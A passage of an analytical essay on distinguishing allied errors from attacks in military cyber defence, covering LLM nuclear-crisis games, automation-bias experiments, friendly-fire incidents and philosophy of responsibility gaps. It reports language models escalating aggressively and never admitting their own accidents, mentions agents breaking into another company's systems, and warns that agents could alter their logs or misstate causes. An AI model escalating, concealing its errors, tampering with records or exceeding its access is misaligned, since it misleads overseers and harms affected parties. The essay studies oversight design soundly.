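Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that changes in the scenario affected the models considerably. The two countries were rivals, so this study also didn't test how models treat allies. The models in both studies are long out of date.

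In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident caused by a technical failure or a misunderstood order. The model knew about its own accident, but its opponent saw only the action.

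The models were often good at judging each other. On a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, Claude's predictions fell within 50 points of the opponent's move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. In one game, Claude concluded that its opponent's announcements were dishonest but that its determination to keep a piece of territory was real. A detector that only matches patterns could not have reasoned about context in this way.

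The models did much worse with accidents, which occurred on 46 turns and in 18 of the 21 games. Payne found that they treated an opponent's accident as deliberate. After one accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 noted that its opponent's announcements were unreliable and attributed this to a "consistent escalation bias". Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. Both times GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less severe action, which an accident then escalated.

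Payne quotes examples of the misreadings but gives no error rate. The models had little evidence to judge by, because an accident and a deliberate move looked identical. In about 105 of some 650 moves, a model acted clearly more aggressively than it had announced. Even if all 46 accidents were among those, more than half were deliberate. These rough figures suggest that it was reasonable for a model to suspect its opponent, but not to rule out an accident, especially if it had just had one itself.

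No people played the game, so we can't conclude from it that leaders would have done better. The game also differs from the duty officer's position in ways that probably encouraged suspicion. The players were enemies competing for territory. They had no liaison officer to telephone and no equivalent of suspending an account while they checked. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which studies whether other languages encourage restraint, points out that all the games were in English.

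GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its highest level of escalation was typically about 175 without a time limit, which is little more than nuclear posturing, and about 900 with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain all of the change. Still, anyone who wants an agent to act within minutes should test it under the same time pressure, because its behaviour without a deadline may be a poor guide.

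Models assumed the worst of a rival in these games but the best of a doctor in the whistleblower studies. The studies used different models and very different tasks, but the role a scenario gives someone may affect a model's interpretation as much as the evidence does. If so, an agent may attribute the same activity to an enemy if its instructions describe an "intrusion" and to a mistake if they describe a "fault on an allied connection". Testers could check this easily by giving an agent the same logs under both descriptions.

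The game also told each model privately when its own escalation was an accident and prompted it to consider saying so, but none ever told its opponent. Silence may have made sense against a rival who would not have believed them. Between allies it would be damaging, because the headquarters' best source on an ally's error is the ally. An alliance that lets agents work across shared links could have ordinary software notify a member whenever another member's agent issues a command that takes effect on its network, so that it need not rely on the agents to report their own accidents.

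## Experiments on people who decide with machine advice

Many plans for automated defence have a person review an agent's recommendation before it takes effect. If the duty officer has to approve closing the allied link, the officer can in principle catch the agent's mistakes, but only if the officer can tell good recommendations from bad ones. People make two kinds of mistake in judging this advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should have led them to reject it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

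Automation bias can cause what psychologists call errors of commission and errors of omission. In the first case, the officer might close the link because the agent wrongly labelled the allied account hostile. In the second, the officer might do nothing because the agent raised no alarm. An approval step doesn't protect against omission, because if the agent files an intruder's login under "allied maintenance", there is no action for anyone to approve.

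### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. Participants practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden.

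After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could change their answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random. This made eight combinations, and in a ninth condition participants received no advice.

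Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

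But changing an answer can be reasonable. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People doing that badly have good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser, and they could not have known that the advice was also no better than chance. The drop to 16% could therefore mean that people who know AI well are more discerning, or just more stubborn. One result suggests that they are more discerning. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

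### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 researchers ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who will become Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
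| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to let the AI mislead them. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, and cared little whether it was a person or an AI, which seems sensible. Kahn and colleagues think military training and lessons on AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public, once chatbots had become common, and volunteered in return for a little course credit. They were also better at the task, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

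The last row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the cadets' figures cover 516 rounds, and 236 cadets would have had only about 524 easier rounds with AI advice between them, including many in which the AI must have agreed with them. So some of the "rejections" were probably cases in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. People may well ignore good advice too often, but 44% is a poor estimate of how often they do.

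Bad advice was probably also easier to resist in the experiment than it would be on a night watch, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. A duty officer would often see the agent's conclusion first. Every round also began with a question, so nobody could make an error of omission.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

Air-defence crews have had to decide in combat whether to act on a machine's advice. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado and killed both men aboard. Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

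The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew thought they were the target. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. They checked for the coded radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery also lacked one set of identification codes, and the communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace had not arrived. The crew had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

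A human in the loop decided to fire at the Tornado, but almost everything the crew could check either came from the same machine or was broken. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisation that relied on the automated settings by default. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* likewise reports that inquiries found failures on all sides.

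The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions while the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. This is another example of the base-rate problem, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, better links between batteries and headquarters, and more operator control over what had been a largely automatic process.

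More trust in a machine would sometimes have saved lives. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's own inquiry points more to a misreading, since the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. If they misread the display, a more accurate system might not have helped, but a clearer screen or another minute could have.

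### Three American jets over Kuwait

A more recent error happened between allies. On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the same day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake and that Kuwait had acknowledged it.

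How it happened was much less clear. Within days, reports blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 that had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) attributed this account to three people familiar with the initial reports but could not confirm it. An unverified video then appeared to show the Kuwaiti jet firing from so close that its pilot could probably have recognised the target by eye. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) noted that nobody outside the investigation knew whether the pilot had made a mistake or acted deliberately.

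Washington called the incident an error before the investigation had established the cause. It could do so because Kuwait admitted responsibility at once and was helping the American operation. That was good evidence of the Kuwaiti government's intentions, but weaker evidence of the pilot's. A headquarters might handle a failed fuel server the same way, accepting an ally's prompt admission as a reason not to retaliate while still investigating the person who used the account.

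Although New Lines Magazine connected the incident with the dangers of AI, it is weak evidence against automation if the reports about the F/A-18 are right, because a human pilot may have made the fatal identification. People also misidentify their own country's forces when no allies are involved. In December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American jet over the Red Sea for a Houthi missile and shot it down. On 4 December 2026 another US aircraft brought down a US F-16 through "incorrect targeting", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz confirmed* (2026).

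### Anger at a machine's accident

People may be less forgiving of a mistake when software makes it. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with US national security experts. In scenarios where an accident killed American troops, the experts thought retaliation was more justified when a rival's AI-enabled weapon was involved than when only human operators were. They were also less willing to take military action on intelligence that an AI had analysed.

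The accident involved a rival, so the finding may not hold for allies. If it does, an ally whose agent breaks a server can expect a harsher reaction than one whose technician mistypes an address, so it has a motive to hide the agent's role. The harsher reaction isn't necessarily biased, because the owner may have been careless to deploy the system, but it doesn't show whether the owner meant harm.

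Knowing that an AI is behind an attack may also slow defenders down. The VCU Wilder School describes simulated attacks that Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University ran with emergency managers and security professionals. Participants hesitated more and doubted their own abilities more when the threat was entirely AI-driven than when it came from human hackers, with or without AI assistance. Such hesitation is welcome before a counterattack, but it does harm when it delays containment.

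### From aircraft to accounts

In the easier rounds of these experiments, a careful observer could work out whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Logins can be harder to tell apart, because an ally and an intruder can leave identical records. Identification also tends to fail differently in cyber operations. A broken transponder makes a friendly aircraft look hostile, as with the Tornado, whereas an intruder using a stolen account looks friendly. Officers trained only on cases where friends look hostile might learn to be lenient at the wrong moments.

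Speed and reversibility matter at least as much. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide and could not recall the missile. An officer who suspends an allied account can restore it after a phone call, so wrongly approving a suspension may lose the ally only an hour's work. But an aircraft soon passes or attacks, whereas an intruder may have been on the network for months and still wipe a server in the next minute.

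Experiments with cyber alerts are closer to the officer's task. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* reports a 2026 experiment in which 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives. Each person handled four alerts with each of four types of explanation, which gives only 96 decisions per type, far too few to measure how often reviewers miss a rare mistake. Again, none of the labels fits an ally's error.

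*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) instead reports on about 14 months in a university's security centre, where researchers built an AI companion and watched analysts use it on live tickets. To decide whether an alert was harmless, the analysts needed both formal procedures and local knowledge of the university's systems, users and recurring alerts. The need for local knowledge is probably the best argument for a human reviewer, but it could weaken because an agent can use any of that knowledge that somebody writes down.

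### People, machines and both together

In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

There seem to be no comparable figures for allied mistakes, but a rough calculation shows how much depends on the reviewer. The first two rows of the table use Begimher and colleagues' error rates for experienced analysts and for Amazon's agent, with the less favourable reading of the agent's false positives. The other two rows cover the case where the agent can contain something only if a reviewer agrees.

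| Who decides | Attacks missed, out of 100 | Harmless cases contained, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 10–15 | 20–30 |
| Agent alone | 3 | 31 |
| Agent, then a reviewer who judges independently | 15 | 8 |
| Agent, then a reviewer who approves nine in ten at random | 13 | 28 |

The third row assumes that the reviewer is as accurate as a typical analyst and makes mistakes unrelated to the machine's. This reviewer prevents 23 wrongful containments but lets through 12 more attacks. If attacks and harmless cases are equally common, the review is worthwhile when a wrongful containment does more than about half as much harm as a missed attack. If harmless cases are ten times as common, the threshold falls to about a twentieth. The inattentive reviewer in the last row lets through nearly as many additional attacks but prevents only three wrongful containments.

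Real reviewers will fall somewhere between those two rows. They read the same logs as the agent, so they will make some of the same errors. An ally's unrecorded typing mistake, for example, could easily mislead both the reviewers and the agent.

### Time, information and authority

A reviewer needs enough time to finish the check. If it takes ten minutes to reach an ally and the agent sends 12 requests an hour, a single officer would need two hours of phone calls for every hour on watch. The officer will then start approving requests without calling. It would be better for the agent to ask less often, or to take a small reversible step first, such as suspending one account, and have the officer confirm or undo it soon afterwards. The Patriot crew had no reversible step, and waiting might have killed them if the software had been right.

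The reviewer also needs information that does not come through the agent. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* points out that a system's design can shape a decision before anyone formally approves it, by what it puts first and which options it makes look credible. An officer who sees only a summary headed "hostile use of allied account" is mostly checking the agent's prose. The original logs, the ally's change orders and a separate telephone line would allow a real check, as would writing down a first opinion before opening the agent's recommendation, which participants in the aircraft experiments had to do. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that independent verification worked best against automation bias, and that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

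Mistakes are harder to catch when an agent is usually right. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an agent is wrong once in 200 recommendations and an officer reviews 20 a week, the officer will see a mistake about once every ten weeks. Supervisors could plant wrong recommendations among the real ones, with safeguards so that none takes effect. This would keep officers alert and let supervisors measure how many errors they catch, which any claim about human oversight ought to include.

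Authority is the easiest of these to overlook. The officer must be able to refuse a recommendation, call the ally and reopen a link without first getting a general's approval. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes a dilemma from the theory of accidents in complex technology. When trouble spreads quickly, someone central needs to be in control, but when a system is hard to understand, the people who know it locally need freedom to act. The night watch and the ally's liaison officer have most of the local knowledge relevant to containment, so they should be able to reverse it themselves. An external response may conflict with operations that neither of them is allowed to know about, so whoever approves it needs access to those plans.

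Formal authority is useless if nobody exercises it. The investigators of the Illinois pump could have called the account's owner but didn't, so a standing instruction to call may help more than a general duty to exercise judgement. Commanders would also have to accept that some of those calls will delay the response to a real attack. An officer who expects punishment for every delay will approve whatever the agent recommends, and may then become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

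## Moral arguments about excuses and responsibility

Whether an officer deserves blame depends on what the officer knew and could control. The same is largely true of an ally who has made a mistake. If a headquarters establishes that an allied technician stopped its fuel server by typing the wrong address, it still has to decide how to treat the technician, whether to complain to the ally and who should pay for the damage.

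### What an excuse changes

*Freedom and Resentment*, a 1962 essay by the philosopher P. F. Strawson, gives an influential account of how people respond to unintended harm. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but you will usually resent only the contempt. Strawson thought that resentment and gratitude are reactions to the attitudes other people show towards us, and that these reactions are central to holding anyone responsible.

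Some excuses concern the act, as when an otherwise ordinary, responsible adult did not know what would happen or could not help it. We may also excuse people because of who or how they are, and the Open University's teaching material on Strawson gives the examples of a child and an addict. Strawson thought we could appropriately take an "objective attitude" to such people, which means managing or treating them rather than resenting them.

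The technician did not know which machine the command would reach, but is still a responsible adult. The headquarters should therefore drop any suspicion of hostility but still expect an explanation, an apology and more care next time. If an AI agent had sent the command to the wrong address, most people would take an objective attitude and retrain it or restrict its access. But somebody in the allied army decided to deploy that agent, and the headquarters can reasonably ask them why.

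Recognising a mistake in the moral sense therefore takes more than labelling an event "not an attack". If the headquarters restores the account without comment because its software classed the shutdown as harmless, it overlooks what the ally owes it. If it still treats the ally as an enemy after a convincing explanation, it is being unjust. Strawson was writing about relations between individuals, and armies don't have feelings, but the officers who run an alliance do, and they have to keep working together.

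### Excuse, justification and negligence

"We didn't mean any harm" can be true in several situations that call for different responses.

| What happened | Kind of case | Does the technician deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|
| The headquarters had sent the ally an out-of-date list of addresses, and the technician relied on it | Excuse | No. Stopping the server was the wrong thing to do, but the technician had good reason to think it was the test machine |
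| The technician saw an intruder using the server to reach a weapons network, could not contact the watch, and stopped it deliberately | Justification | No. Stopping the server was the right thing to do, despite the harm |
| The technician was in a hurry and skipped the usual check of the address | Negligence | Yes, though far less than for sabotage |

The justified shutdown isn't an error if the intruder was real. Philosophers disagree about whether the technician, if mistaken about the intruder, has a justification or only an excuse, but on either view it matters how reasonable the belief was.

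Negligence is easy to overlook because the technician meant no harm. A system that searches only for hostile intent would treat a careless technician and a misinformed one alike. The headquarters should complain to the ally if the technician was careless, but correct its own list if the technician was misinformed.

Whatever the technician was thinking, the headquarters may still need to suspend the account to protect the next server, and it can do this without accusing anyone.

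Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, also distinguishes blame from what he calls moral liability for damages, a duty to compensate the victim. He suggests it may sometimes be fair to make people pay for harm they are not to blame for. An ally might therefore owe the headquarters compensation for an innocent mistake. But it would be odd to demand payment if the headquarters had supplied the wrong address, and a technician who stopped a real intruder deserves thanks.

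### The argument for a responsibility gap

The harder case is an allied AI agent that stops the fuel server without being told to. Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the ordinary rule for machines, under which someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A machine that learns doesn't fit this rule. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to traffic in a tall building and leaves an executive stranded, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

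Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for what it does, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be tried for the crime. The programmers may have warned buyers that the aircraft might choose the wrong targets, and the commander did not choose this one. A court could not punish the aircraft either, because it cannot suffer.

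Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. A machine that learns can act in ways that its makers and users can neither predict nor control.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame the makers or users for those actions.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
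5. Some harms therefore leave nobody to blame.
6. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so it is wrong to fight with such machines.

Sparrow compared these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to be fully responsible. An army could always blame the commander, but Sparrow thought this would sometimes punish officers for things they could not have controlled.

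### Control over the risk

The third step is the weak point, because people can control a risk without controlling each action. Suppose tests show that an agent wrongly closes an allied link once in every 1,000 decisions, and the headquarters lets it make 500 decisions a week. The commander should expect about one wrongful closure every two weeks. Nobody can predict which link the agent will close, but the commander chose to accept that rate and can be asked whether it was worth it.

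Matthias considered a reply like this in a footnote and answered that a statistic does not guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. But a statistic does help if the question is who accepted the risk. Sparrow allowed that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible when a shell lands off target, but he thought the comparison failed once a weapon truly chose its own targets. Even then, somebody decides where to send the weapon, just as somebody at the headquarters decides which accounts the agent may suspend, how many it may suspend at once and who can reverse its decisions.

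Königs makes a similar point with the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the dangers. The vehicle injures bystanders in a way that she could not have predicted, but she is still to blame because she was negligent. On his view, a responsibility gap can arise only when everyone has taken proper care and nobody meant any harm. He challenges those who believe in such gaps to specify when that happens.

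Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that this asks the impossible of engineers, since nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do. But he uses "autonomous" in a strict sense, close to having free will, and says a machine was not truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into the particular action. By that standard, the AI agents of 2026 probably create no responsibility gap, because their makers train them and their owners give them goals, tools and permissions. Matthias's version of the gap requires only unpredictability, which today's agents do have, but unpredictability alone doesn't excuse an owner who took no precautions.

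Past incidents also weaken some excuses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so no owner can now plausibly say that such an escape was unimaginable.

There may well be nobody to blame for the remaining errors, those made by well-tested agents whose owners were careful, but the same is true of many ordinary accidents. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and the delay in radio signals. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance. An alliance could do the same for blameless cyber accidents, for example through a shared compensation fund.

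Others deny that a responsibility gap exists. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption that it does, which is shared by those who want to ban such machines and those who want to bridge the gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. An army already has many responses short of blaming a culprit, such as demanding an explanation, withdrawing permission or ordering retraining, and could use them after an agent's error. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that the harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

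### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another reply is that someone could volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept a "blank check" of responsibility for whatever an autonomous machine does. In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard developed a related idea they call a moral gambit, in which the people who design, build or deploy an autonomous weapon accept responsibility beforehand for its unpredictable effects as well as the intended ones. They must do so willingly and understand the system well. Taddeo and Blanchard would allow this only for non-lethal uses, because lethal uses would gamble with other people's lives.

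Their proposal concerns physical weapons, but it suits containment fairly well. Before an agent is deployed, a named commander could study its test results, set its limits and tell allies which person will answer for its mistakes, so that the ally whose link closed at 02:10 would know whom to call.

However, a person can accept blame without deserving it. A general who signs for everything may only be volunteering as a scapegoat. Consent is also doubtful in an organisation that runs on orders. If the duty officer has to sign a form at the start of each shift or lose the posting, the signature is weak evidence of consent.

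Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armed forces would enforce such a promise. His main example is a decision made by people, the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to stop an attack by Islamic State, then admitted in September that it had been a tragic mistake. In December it announced that nobody would be punished. The investigation had found no violations of law, so some would call this a blameless error and others impunity. Either way, having people make the decision did not guarantee that anyone would be held to account, so it would be unfair to compare AI agents with an army that always finds and punishes the right person.

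### Whether a gap would matter

Königs also argues that a responsibility gap would do little harm if it did exist. He rejects the worry that people would become careless if nobody could blame them, arguing that carelessness is itself blameworthy, so a gap never protects anyone who has been careless.

Königs then turns to Sparrow's claim about just war. The usual rules of just war require armies to attack only military targets, to keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means available. An army could obey all three even if nobody was responsible for what its machines did. Sparrow's deeper reason was that killing people when nobody will take responsibility for their deaths is disrespectful, because it treats them like vermin. Königs answers that an army can show respect in other ways, and that the best way is to avoid killing civilians, which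 might even require autonomous weapons.

Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity that bothers nobody would not be a calamity. This seems right, because an ally whose operation is ruined loses something when nobody can be held responsible. But the definition doesn't establish how large that loss is, and it could still be smaller than the harm done by a slower or less accurate human watch.

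Sparrow's argument also concerns decisions that threaten human life. Suspending an account will rarely do that, so his conclusion does not rule out automated containment. It applies more strongly to an external response that might disable a hospital's computers.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

In practice, an institution may blame whoever was closest to the machine, whereas a responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. *Moral crumple zones*, an *Observer* column about her work, applies the term to the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car.

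Suppose an agent detects what looks like a fast-moving intrusion and asks the duty officer to approve 300 account suspensions in ten minutes, which leaves two seconds for each. One suspension cuts off an allied medical unit. The log will record the officer's approval, and an inquiry could easily stop there. But the officer could not have checked that request without delaying the others, and may never have heard of the medical unit.

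The agent's hidden assumptions would add to the unfairness. For example, it might treat an account active at 02:00 as suspicious, which makes sense in an office but not in a field hospital. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* argues that operators cannot be fully to blame for harm caused by statistical assumptions or biases they were never told about. It also doubts that anyone else would be held accountable, because the designers are probably protected from liability and the leaders who chose the system are unlikely to face a court martial.

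Operators can still be at fault. If the screen had displayed a warning that the account belonged to a medical unit, and the officer could have paused the whole batch, approving it would have been negligent. To assign blame fairly, an inquiry would have to establish what the officer could see, how much time there was, and what would have happened to an officer who refused.

### Control without approving every action

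The usual remedy is to insist on "meaningful human control". In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it. Tracing requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

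The 300 approvals probably fail both conditions. The commander would want the agent to spare a medical unit's account, but the agent had no way to identify it, so its behaviour could not track that reason. The outcome traces back to an officer who clicked a button without understanding the consequences. Having a human in the loop therefore does not guarantee meaningful control.

Control can also be meaningful when nobody approves each step. Suppose a commander has seen the agent's test results, given it a current list of medical accounts, required it to stop after ten suspensions, and made sure the watch can reverse any of them. The agent then responds to the reasons that matter most, and the outcome can be traced to someone who understood the system. The commander may still have overlooked something, these two conditions are hard to measure, and allies may disagree about whose reasons the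 agent should follow. Even so, an inquiry would do better to ask whether the conditions were met than whether somebody pressed "approve".

Matthias discussed a machine that diagnoses cancer where no specialist is available, and pointed out that nobody would need it if an expert could verify every result. Sparrow thought that human approval would avoid the problem he raised for a while, but that faster weapons and vulnerable communication links would push armies to abandon it. He also noted that pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe have already handed over part of the decision.

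### Understanding accountability

Critics of delegation often say that machines "can't do accountability". This could mean that a machine cannot understand accountability, that nobody can hold it accountable, or that it cannot help people hold one another accountable. The evidence for each of these claims is quite different.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes a strong case that machines cannot understand accountability. It argues that systems built by optimisation cannot respond to norms, however well they imitate people who do. A person who owes an ally an explanation can feel bound to give it even when silence would be easier. On this view, a machine gives one only because its training rewarded similar behaviour. If so, responsibility stays entirely with the people who design, deploy and operate it.

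The case against starts from Matthias's observation that we cannot look into other people's heads either, so we judge their understanding by examinations, introductions and other tests of behaviour. By that standard, language models have some understanding, since they can often tell who in a story acted knowingly and who had a duty to prevent harm. They are less reliable at acting on this understanding. In Payne's crisis games, no model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident.

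Whether an AI agent can feel an obligation may stay unknown for a long time. The headquarters would do better to test whether an agent reports its own errors, names the people affected and stops when told to. An agent could do all of this without feeling any obligation. Feeling one doesn't guarantee such conduct either, since an officer who does may still hide a mistake.

### Being held accountable

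The claim that nobody can hold a machine accountable has better support. Sparrow argues that punishment requires a kind of suffering that we would regret inflicting on the innocent. Champagne adds that blame cannot deter a machine that doesn't care about it. It is also unclear what to punish, since the same model might be running at 50 headquarters, and deleting one copy would leave the other 49 unchanged. Worse, formally blaming the software could let its owners escape responsibility.

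Some philosophers disagree. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes a case for punishing the machines, and Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, looks for a workable sense in which people could hold them responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can grant for practical purposes, without first settling whether an AI is conscious. An alliance might, for example, register each agent separately, require a deposit against damage and suspend its licence after an error. Ordinary people may accept some of this, since *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that they spread responsibility across people and AI systems.

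These measures could be useful, but most are ways of managing a machine, which is closer to Strawson's objective attitude than to blame. Someone other than the machine would also have to fund the deposit. An ally that has lost a night's fuel deliveries wants someone who can explain the decision, pay for the damage and promise to change the policy. At present only people and their institutions have the authority to do these things.

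### Helping people hold one another accountable

The last claim, that machines cannot help people hold one another accountable, is the weakest of the three. An agent can record every file it opened, every command it sent and the exact time of each, while people remember such details much less reliably, especially under stress. Without the ship's recorded data, investigators of the *Vincennes* shootdown would have had to rely largely on what the crew remembered.

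People also have reasons to distort their accounts of what happened. Chomanski quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian casualties in Afghanistan, which criticised US military justice for relying heavily on soldiers' own accounts. Soldiers had little incentive to report possible violations, and commanders had little incentive to investigate when their own judgement might be questioned.

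Investigators can also rerun an agent's decision, which they cannot do with an officer. Suppose an agent closed the allied link when it had no change order. Investigators could give it the same evidence 100 times, then another 100 times with a change order added. If it closes the link in 92 of the first 100 runs and 8 of the second, the missing order probably caused the closure, and whoever failed to send it should explain why. This works only if the owners have kept the same version of the model and all the inputs it received that night.

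A log shows what an agent did, but the agent's written explanation may not give the real cause. An agent with enough access could also alter the log, so it needs to be stored where the agent cannot reach it. Responsibility can also be spread too widely for any log to show who is responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* warns of this where many autonomous agents interact, and *The Accountability Horizon* offers a proof that accountability becomes impossible in groups of people and agents under certain formal conditions. The proof applies only where those conditions hold, so armed forces have a reason to design systems that do not meet them.

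*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the idea of a responsibility gap into two, one about knowledge and the other about misplaced control. Logs can help with the first, when someone is responsible but nobody knows who. When a duty officer has only two seconds to think, which is a problem of control, logs can't provide more time, but an inquiry can use them to prove how little the officer had.

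Even perfect records are useless if nobody with authority reads them. Amnesty pointed out that a commander could stop a prosecution however strong the case, and an ally may refuse to release logs that would expose a secret operation. Allies could agree in advance which records each will hand over after an incident, and let a joint team examine the secret ones. They would need similar rules for people's messages and phone calls, because an inquiry that could read only the agent's records would probably blame the agent's owner.

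## The law on responding to the wrong party

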